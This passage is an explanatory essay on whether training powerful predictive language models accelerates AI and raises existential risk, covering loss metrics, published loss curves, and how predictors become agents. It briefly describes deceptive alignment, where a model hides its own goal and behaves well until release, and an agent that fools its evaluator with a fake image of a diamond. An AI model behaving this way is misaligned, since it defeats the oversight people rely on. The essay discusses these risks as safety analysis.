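# Whether Building Powerful Predictive Models Speeds Up AI and Raises Existential Risk

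## What predictive models are and the argument that building them is dangerous

A predictive model is an AI system trained only to give accurate probabilities for data it has not seen, such as the next piece of a text or the next image from a camera. The best-known examples are large language models before companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn them into chatbots and software assistants. Some AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, would like to rely on systems that only predict, because they expect these to be easier to make safe than systems that pursue goals. Critics object that building a strong predictor brings dangerous AI closer, whatever its builders intend. The usual reply is that somebody else will build the same predictor anyway.

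The argument concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the dispute is about timelines, which here means the time left until AI could cause a catastrophe. If timelines shorten, researchers have less time to learn how to control such an AI before somebody switches it on.

### Pretraining, loss and perplexity

Language models learn to predict during pretraining, the first stage of their training. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers inside it, are random. At each position in a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program converts the probability given to the actual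 next token into a penalty, then adjusts the weights to make the real text more probable. The network picks up whatever regularities in the text reduce the penalty, without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts of chemistry.

That penalty, averaged over the text, is the loss. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of T tokens:

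loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Suppose a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5. Its loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. With base-2 logarithms, which Greene uses, the same loss is exactly one bit per token. Each token would take one bit to store if the model's predictions were used to compress the text, which is why researchers often call a predictor a compressor.

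The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half averages 0.5, but its loss is about 1.20 and its perplexity 3.3, compared with 0.69 and 2 for a model that always assigns 0.5. If a model assigns zero probability to a token that then appears, its loss is infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* to show that high loss does not always mean low ability. Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable.

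In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026) reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, which is almost exactly the coin-tossing model's loss. However, these figures come from one dataset and one family of models. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the score changes with the data and with how text is cut into tokens, so a loss of 0.69 at another company could mean something different.

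### Predictors and agents

A language model can't easily reach a low loss on varied text without some grasp of what the text is about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a book-length treatment of predictors as a route to safer AI, compares a model's training data to the output of a camera. The world produces events, people write about some of them, and software collects part of the writing. To predict what this "camera" will show, a model must represent a good deal of the world, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

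The comparison also shows that a predictor is limited to forecasting the recording, which can be wrong. A thief might steal a diamond from a vault and leave a screen in front of the security camera showing a picture of the diamond. The correct forecast of the camera's footage would then be an image of a diamond in a vault, even though the diamond is gone.

People steer a predictive model by conditioning, which means specifying a situation and having the model predict what follows. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report that appears a year later. The simplest form of conditioning is an ordinary prompt to a language model.

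An agent, by contrast, is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Given the history of a share price, a predictor returns probabilities for tomorrow's price, while an agent with the goal of making money would buy or sell. Developers usually move a predictor towards being an agent through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for outputs that score well instead of for accurate prediction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models at this stage learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn at this stage.

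The leading commercial systems have gone through both stages, so they are not pure predictors in any simple sense. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible, but uncertain, that a model after reinforcement learning on human feedback is still a predictor, now fixed on one kind of situation. If the training has instead produced an agent, their methods for keeping predictors safe would no longer apply.

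### Why some researchers consider prediction the safer basis

The case for building predictive models starts from the fear of deceptive alignment, in which a model might acquire its own goal during training and behave well only so that it is released and can pursue that goal freely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is less likely when the training objective is simple. Any highly capable model needs a detailed internal picture of the world. A model meant to satisfy human preferences must also locate those preferences within that picture, and they are complicated. A hidden goal might be much simpler, and training may favour simple solutions. When the objective is prediction, a hidden goal mostly loses this advantage, because nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world and the remaining instruction, to minimise the loss, is "almost trivial to encode".

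Their other main reason is that developers can train each prediction independently of the others, a point emphasized by Rubi Hudson, a co-author who has continued to defend the approach. If training scores each prediction only on its own accuracy, it gives the model no reason to accept a worse answer now for the sake of influence later, as deception would require. For the same reason, a pure predictor should not try to take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts.

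This argument is comparative and theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues call prediction the easiest problem of its type that they know of, but they don't claim it is solved. They list several ways a predictor could still do great harm. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts them well must be able to represent such plans, and reinforcement learning might lead the model to use that ability in its own behaviour. A model could also end up predicting the output of a hostile AI system and so reproduce it. The simplicity argument depends on a judgement about which solutions training will favour, which they could not check because they lacked the tools to look inside a large model.

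### The argument in four premises

Even these advocates grant a large part of the objection. The existence of powerful predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues write, "seems likely to rapidly contract AI timelines". Set out in full, the argument against building them has four premises:

1. Better prediction brings more general capability.
2. A strong predictor is easy to turn into an agent or to put to work on AI research.
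3. The work in question makes such models arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
4. Earlier arrival raises existential risk.

It follows that the work raises existential risk. The danger comes from what other people do with the model or with what they learn from it, so the argument can hold even if the predictor itself never misbehaves and everything in the safety case above is correct.

"Capability" in the first premise means what a system can do, not whether it is safe. The premise covers models that learn from very broad data and excludes narrow ones such as weather forecasting models. Pachocki holds a strong version of the premise, in which modern AI techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. His view can be tested against the measured record.

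The second premise concerns the risk from what people could use a predictor to do. Safety researchers may want to ask it for safety research, but anyone with access can ask it for research on making AI more powerful. Hubinger and colleagues add that training a frontier predictor is very expensive, while trying a new prompt on one is cheap. One team's careful habits therefore do little to restrain the next team that has a comparable model.

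The relevant quantity for the third premise is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in June after three years of work, and a rival working independently would have finished an equivalent one that August. The counterfactual acceleration is two months, even though the work took three years.

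The fourth premise is that speeding up AI by some number of months raises risk. Larsen and colleagues argue for slowing AI development now on the grounds that methods for aligning and controlling AI, security at the companies, and society's readiness for AI that improves itself are all inadequate. If they are right, each month of delay has value, provided somebody uses it to close those gaps.

"They would be built anyway" is a denial of premise 3. If it is true, the acceleration is zero and premise 4 does not apply. A person can make this reply without disputing the other premises, and while believing that large predictors are very dangerous. But for the reply to succeed, somebody else would have to build the models at about the same time, not just eventually, since building an inevitable model two years earlier is still acceleration.

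Another defence accepts that building predictive models speeds up AI but disputes that the harm outweighs the benefit. It appeals to differential acceleration, which means speeding up abilities useful for safety more than those that bring danger closer. Anyone making this defence must estimate both effects, and cannot settle the matter by pointing to competitors.

### Three activities with unequal exposure

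"Developing predictive models" can mean training stronger predictors, studying how to use predictors safely, or publishing and demonstrating what they can do. People who disagree about the argument sometimes have different activities in mind, and the third premise is much more plausible for some of these activities than for others.

The argument applies directly to training stronger predictors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, examines the losses that OpenAI had released for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The test set is small, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the acceleration is an artefact of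 measurement, though the blog doubts it. Either way, each of these models is a stronger predictor of the kind the first two premises describe. A company that trains one can deny that it has sped up AI only by pointing to what other companies are doing.

Studying how to use predictive models is different from building them, as some small experiments by Hubinger and colleagues illustrate. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced general remarks about what a solution would involve. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. They also showed a related model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which is weak evidence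 that it treated text from the future as fiction.

This work used models that OpenAI had already built and released, so it could hardly have sped up their development. It could still have contributed to AI capabilities, because a technique that gets better answers out of a predictor works for everybody. Researchers call such an unintended contribution from safety research a capabilities externality, and here it was probably tiny. The objection would apply in full to a safety team that trained its own frontier predictor in order to study it.

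Publishing results falls somewhere between, and can either raise or lower the risk. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. Such a curve can show rivals that further investment in pretraining still yields gains. Hubinger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that once people know a capability is achievable, another group becomes substantially more likely to produce it. They therefore wanted some secrecy about what the strongest predictors can do.

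Yet Pachocki published the figures in support of a plan to slow down. He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and supported it with reservations. They warned that companies could game the measure, as the missing letter Z example shows, and that existing predictors may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warned that unless the limit covered algorithms, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. This would create an overhang, meaning capability that existing models, chips or money already allow but nobody has yet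 realised, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

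## Does better prediction bring more general capability?

The first premise, that better prediction brings more general capability, has a simple mathematical core. Let P stand for the true probabilities of the next token and Q for a model's. Over enough fresh text, the model's average loss comes to

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the part nobody could predict, such as the digits of a random password. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities (Q) are from the true ones (P), and is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Training cannot change H(P), so it lowers the loss only by moving Q towards P. Every regularity in the text that the model fails to use therefore adds to its loss.

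### Why a low loss should require knowledge

Models learn the easiest regularities early, such as common words and stock phrases. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens through five pretraining runs of English models. The models produced short, repetitive phrases before they produced longer, coherent text. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, at similar points in different runs. A smooth average loss can therefore hide many abrupt changes in what a model predicts well.

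Once a model has learned the simple patterns in text, it can reduce its loss further only by better predicting tokens that depend on something harder. After "The capital of Burkina Faso is", grammar narrows the options to a place name, but the model needs to know the fact to predict "Ouagadougou". To complete "347 × 12 =", it needs to be able to multiply. When a maintenance log records a closed valve and then a pressure reading, a model can predict the reading more easily if it represents the valve as controlling the pressure. According to The Decoder, Pachocki has described pretraining as building a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

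Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, illustrated this in a 2023 essay with a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting each line from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. Although no model will manage this for large primes, the example shows that achieving low loss can require more ability than the people who wrote the training data had.

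### How loss can fall without much understanding

The same arithmetic shows how weak the pressure to learn something can be. Suppose that learning an obscure fact raises a model's probability for the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the fact matters once in a million tokens, the average loss per token falls by about 0.0000022. Learning a fact or skill that is rare in the data may therefore barely lower the average loss, even if it is very useful to somebody.

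A model can also lower its loss by learning rules of thumb. For example, the answer to 347 × 12 is 4,164. A model that can't multiply might have learned only that 7 × 2 ends in 4, and that products of about this size tend to begin with 4. If it spreads its probability evenly over the hundred four-digit numbers that begin and end with 4, its total loss on the answer is ln 100, or about 4.6. That is half the loss of 9.1 it would have if it guessed evenly among all four-digit numbers.

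Similarly, a model can predict storms in weather reports from falling barometers without representing what causes what. This confusion would hurt its predictions only on unusual text, such as a story in which somebody tampers with the barometer. A better predictor also has to reproduce human mistakes more faithfully, because a common error in the training text is a likely next token. So a model may have learned the correct answer and still give a wrong one when asked to continue a carelessly written document.

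Finally, an average doesn't show where an improvement came from. A fall in loss of 0.15 could mean that the probability of one token in twenty, the one that depends on understanding the program, has risen from 0.05 to nearly 1. It could equally mean that the probability of every token has risen by about 16 per cent, for example from 0.80 to 0.93 on brackets, indentation and boilerplate. Users would notice the first change at once but might never notice the second. We can't tell from theory alone which kind of improvement training produces, so the premise has to be tested by measurement.

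### What the early experiments found

In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, who then worked with OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In the team's fit, loss was proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times as much computing power cut loss by about 11 per cent. Developers could use these trends to predict a model's loss, but could learn little from them about what people could do with the model.

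Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind addressed that question more directly in 2022. They trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but at a quarter of the size and on about four times as much data. Chinchilla predicted text better and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their formula for loss included a constant of about 1.69, their estimate of H(P) for that text, which neither more data nor a larger model could remove.

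Zhengxiao Du and colleagues ran the most direct early test in 2024. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks they tested, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance was no better than random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. These thresholds appeared even with continuous scoring, which answers the suspicion that all-or-nothing scoring had created them.

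That is good evidence that lower loss brings broader ability, but only under the conditions of the experiment. Du and colleagues used the same body of text, tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and network design throughout, and they tested models before any large-scale reinforcement learning. Leading models since late 2024 differ from one another in all of these respects. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that researchers at Google DeepMind showed in a January 2026 preprint that lower perplexity doesn't automatically mean a better model.

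### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

Pachocki argues that tracking progress in prediction is key to understanding "the arc of advances in AI". Others can examine that claim using the losses he published in November 2026, which were all measured on OpenAI's own code. KIberblick lists these losses alongside the abilities Pachocki links to them. The typical probability in the table below is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

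| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |

The differences in loss look small beside the change in what the models can do, partly because they apply to every token and add up over a text. The newer model's loss is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, which adds up to 15 over a function 100 tokens long. On average, then, the newer model gives the real text of such a function a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times higher. The improvement may also be concentrated in the few tokens that require the most understanding, as in the one-in-twenty example.

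The share of avoidable loss that an improvement removes also depends on the floor, H(P), which is unknown. If H(P) for OpenAI's code were zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 16 per cent of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.60, the same step would cut the avoidable loss by almost half, from 0.31 to 0.16. According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the figure can go, and that small improvements close to the floor would correspond to large advances.

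His most striking evidence comes from mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared "one after another" in a single thread on the company's internal chat. The timing fits the premise well, but a new flagship model usually also brings new reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and better software around it. We can't tell from the published losses how much each of these contributed.

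Pachocki also matched abilities to losses after the fact. In a reaction collected by Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet, which makes his forecast for that range hard to refute. For now, the loss is more useful for predicting that something important is coming than for predicting what it will be.

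*An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 2026, offers evidence that separates pretraining from later stages somewhat better. Pachocki (2026) writes that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even when they don't reason in words at all. Reinforcement learning has developed step-by-step reasoning more than any other ability, so gains without such reasoning suggest that better prediction is responsible. He gives no figures, but he lists the finding as a problem, because OpenAI monitors its models by reading their written reasoning, so he had little reason to exaggerate it.

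### The faster fall in loss during 2026

Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the newer model in the table. On the trend lines that Cotra and Denain fitted, a fall of that size would take nearly seven years at the rate before February 2026 (0.022 a year) and slightly under one year at the rate since then (0.156 a year). If capability followed loss closely, 2026 should have brought roughly seven years' worth of the earlier progress.

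The earlier line can mislead, though, because it averages a quick drop in loss and a long plateau. About 0.08 of the decline had happened by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Don't Worry About the Vase notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the bend reflects OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained a few progressively larger models in quick succession, using computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that time as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't insist that the account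 is right, but thinks it is the "null hypothesis to beat". If it is correct, the recent rate of 0.156 a year partly reflects a backlog of research and should fall once OpenAI has worked through it.

*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish site Techkoll, summarises METR's own cautions about inferring capability from the bend. The estimated speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend. There is also no similar speed-up in two measures of what models can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own Capability Index, each of which combines results from many tests into one score. METR's researchers would have expected a similar bend in both, because they think loss probably relates to at least some aspects of intelligence.

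Three of them, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use additional output, meaning the long reasoning they write before answering. Using output better can raise test scores while barely changing loss. If OpenAI relied mainly on this kind of improvement until 2025 and more on pretraining afterwards, scores could climb steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that receives less review than its reports.

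The bend may also be missing because a capability index has no natural unit. Its designers choose a statistical model that turns test results into points, and a ten-point gain at one level need not represent as much ability as a ten-point gain at another. So an acceleration in ability could show up only partly in the index, just as an acceleration in loss could exaggerate it. The missing bend still counts against any simple rule that converts loss into capability.

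### Capability gains that loss misses

Anthropic's reply gave the clearest counterexamples. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection concerns what happens after that stage. He compared the losses of several well-known models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch index. The Japanese site oaoage gives the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The losses in the table are on OpenAI's scale.

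| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to that training. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

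GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code clearly better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower, which is evidence against treating loss as a measure of intelligence. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, however, supports the idea that better prediction brings more capability. Both lacked the reasoning training of the o-series, and GPT-4.5 predicted better and scored 10 points higher. Lower loss seems to have helped when the later training was roughly similar, and reinforcement learning helped more when the loss was the same.

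The timing of the industry's progress fits this reading. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general acceleration to when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and models that reason in writing. These changes came within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores doubled their pace only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations, and that the two companies adopted it at different times.

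At OpenAI, capability growth accelerated while loss was almost flat. Loss later dropped quickly, with no visible acceleration in capability. Over a year or two, changes in loss have been a poor predictor of changes in the capability scores.

These gains may be less general than they appear on the index. Epoch AI also examined results from a test called WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on that test followed a single straight line. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of situation. Pachocki also observes in *An Alien Mind* that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Since the premise is about general capability, a 22-point gain on tests that resemble the training tasks may overstate how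 far reinforcement learning closes the gap. But one test can't establish the size of any overstatement.

### How little information reinforcement learning supplies

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to expect prediction to remain the foundation even when reinforcement learning produces the visible gains. In pretraining, a model receives feedback on every token. In the reinforcement learning used for reasoning, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single grade of right or wrong. That grade carries at most one bit of information, and only if success and failure were equally likely. When a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each grade carries about 0.08 bits on average.

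Ord estimated that the move to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The reduction is greater for longer tasks because the model does more work for each reward. On this view, reinforcement learning could not have supplied most of what a reasoning model knows about chemistry, law or programming. It selects and strengthens ways of using knowledge the model acquired earlier.

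The argument is about the quantity of information, but some bits are far more useful than others. A verdict that teaches a model to check its work may be worth more than thousands of predictions about punctuation. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that a comparatively small amount of information can greatly improve a model. Still, given Ord's estimate, a developer probably couldn't start with a weak predictor and replace pretraining with reinforcement learning at an acceptable cost.

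Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply it. Pachocki's account of GPT-4 as the starting point for reasoning models suggests that a predictor has to reach a certain level before this later training helps. A direct test would give the same reinforcement learning to a series of predictors with different losses, and none of the published comparisons does this.

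### Why the companies' scales don't match

Anthropic's curve is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own code. If one company's collection contains more boilerplate, a model will have a lower loss on it without being any better. Oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, and even that comparison requires some caution. If half the tokens in one collection are so predictable that every model gets them right, an improvement on the remaining tokens will lower the average loss only half as much as it would in a collection with no such tokens.

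The choice of tokenizer also affects the average loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 250 on the same file. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the average losses are 0.83 and 1.00. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, this may affect OpenAI's series too, because the company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, so without a correction the switch would hide some of the improvement between those models.

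With these qualifications, Anthropic's curve partly supports the claim that loss fell faster in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had been catching up, as gw suggests, but two companies are too few to settle the question.

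A developer can also change its model's loss deliberately. Kaplan warns that choices about the training setup and test format can affect the loss. A company could lower its loss on internal code by training on more code of that kind, with little benefit elsewhere, or keep the loss high by preparing the model in a way that suits the test poorly. This matters most if the industry adopts limits on loss, which would give companies a reason to manipulate it. It matters less for the historical record, since the older models predate any proposal for such limits.

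Ord was also concerned that OpenAI tests on code and has trained its recent models with more emphasis on code, in which case the curve could show specialisation rather than general improvement. Ivanov's November 2026 analysis of models whose weights anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this problem. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of recent text (web, code and miscellaneous) and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Models that predicted one mixture well generally predicted the others well, and the choice of mixture hardly affected the results. This makes Ord's concern less pressing, although OpenAI could have specialised more than the developers in this sample.

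### How much of capability prediction accounts for

Ivanov's analysis also gives the best available estimate of how much of recent progress goes with better prediction. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the underlying predictor) + c × (release date)

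The two variables together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so among models with equally good underlying predictors, one released a year later would score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast as progress overall (interval 35 to 75 per cent). The rest of the progress, roughly half, was associated with falling loss.

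The estimate is a correlation among 19 models, so it can't precisely separate the causes. Developers who train better predictors probably also have more money and computing power for everything else, which would make loss look more important than it is. The release date stands in for all improvements outside pretraining, including better reinforcement learning and use of long answers. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. A developer that could not improve its predictor might put far more effort into later training, and the sample doesn't show how well that would work.

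OpenAI's record suggests that the share of progress due to better prediction can vary a lot over time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly all the progress came from outside pretraining, but during 2026 prediction improved quickly and probably contributed much more. There may be no single correct share, because pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to multiply each other's effects. Reinforcement learning can draw little knowledge out of a weak predictor, and much of a strong predictor's ability goes unused without reinforcement learning, as happened with GPT-4.5.

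The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than Pachocki's. Other things being equal, a better predictor is more capable across a wide range of tasks, and recent evidence gives no reason to think this has stopped. But capability can also rise quickly when prediction hardly improves. A group that trains a stronger predictor should expect it to make more capable AI possible, but how capable that AI becomes also depends on what developers do with the model after training.

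## How a predictor becomes an agent or speeds up AI research

The simplest thing a developer can do with a trained predictor is to put it inside a program that acts on its predictions. The program repeats four steps:

1. Propose several possible actions.
2. Use the predictor to forecast what would follow from each one.
3. Score the forecasts against a goal.
4. Take the action with the best score, record what happens, and start again.

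In symbols, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

expected score(a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × U(o)

Here h is everything recorded so far, o is a possible outcome, P is the predictor's probability for that outcome if the program takes action a, and U is the number of points the developer gives the outcome. The sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose a 100-seat concert hall uses the program to price its tickets, and the predictor gives these forecasts:

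| Price | Forecast | Expected sales | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 90% chance of 100 sales, 10% chance of 60 | 96 | £1,920 |
| £30 | 50% chance of 100 sales, 50% chance of 60 | 80 | £2,400 |
| £40 | 10% chance of 100 sales, 90% chance of 40 | 46 | £1,840 |

With the same predictor, the program charges £30 when the score is revenue and £20 when the developer changes the score to attendance. The goal is set in a line of code that anyone can rewrite, so a predictor's lack of goals doesn't limit what people can make from it.

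Besides forecasting the results of plans, a language model can propose and score them. Listing every plan soon becomes impossible, since ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans, but a model can propose a few sensible ones by predicting what an experienced manager would try. It can then score each outcome by predicting what a person would say about it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent of this type, in which a developer trains a model to choose actions whose forecast results are predicted to satisfy a human, so nobody has to write down the goal. They think this may be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, without further research. This is part of why they expect powerful predictors to bring AGI sooner.

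The predicted human sees only predicted observations, though. In the example of the stolen diamond, the predicted human would approve of a screen showing a picture of the diamond as readily as the diamond itself, so the agent might learn to put up screens. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report the information it has about the vault "eliciting latent knowledge". The problem is a serious obstacle to using such an agent safely but much less of an obstacle to building one, since a developer in a hurry could ignore it and still have a system that makes money.

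Hudson goes further and argues that an agent that chooses actions by their consequences must contain a predictor, because it has to predict those consequences. Turning a predictor into an agent takes only some surrounding software, known as scaffolding, to propose actions and evaluate outcomes. Hudson concludes that superhuman predictors and superhuman agents will by default arrive at the same time. The first laboratory to build a superhuman predictor could use it to lower existential risk, but could also add the scaffolding and deploy an AGI.

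### What the loop needs besides prediction

Getting good actions out of the scaffolding is harder than writing it. One difficulty is that predicting what will happen if we charge £40 is different from predicting what usually happened when halls charged £40. Halls may have charged that much mainly for famous performers, who would have filled the room at almost any price. A predictor trained on those halls' records could treat the price as a sign of fame and forecast a full house, and the program would then charge £40 for an unknown singer. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this kind of error and showed that a model has to treat its own actions as interventions in the world instead of as evidence about it. One remedy is reinforcement learning, which lets the system act and trains it on the results.

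The loop also tends to select plans that the predictor overrates. If a thousand proposed plans are all worthless but the predictor overrates ten of them, choosing the highest score will select one of those ten. Long plans are also likely to fail unless each step is very reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful.

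Early scaffolding was easy to add but achieved little alone. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that ran the model in a loop and let it pursue goals on the internet. It attracted wide attention but often got stuck repeating itself. Better scaffolding helped. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton gave GPT-4 simple commands for searching, editing and running code, and without any new training it fixed 12.5 per cent of a set of real software problems. The best earlier result from a model that could not interact with the code was 3.8 per cent.

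Further training made a larger difference. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3-Base, a pretrained model, by rewarding correct answers to problems that software could check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model's success rate on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later put the cost of its reasoning training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for training the underlying model. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments, and solving competition problems is very different from acting in the world. Still, the result shows that a developer with a strong predictor can sometimes make it much more capable at little extra cost.

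Hudson's claim is therefore too strong for the predictors of 2023, which did not become competent agents when people wrapped software around them. It may be right about superhuman predictors, since a model that could accurately forecast the results of its own actions would avoid most of these errors. But developers have already used reinforcement learning to turn weaker models into capable agents, before anyone has built a superhuman pure predictor.

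### Why competition favours agents over tools

People can also leave out the fourth step and keep the predictor as a tool. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger from advanced AI this way. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

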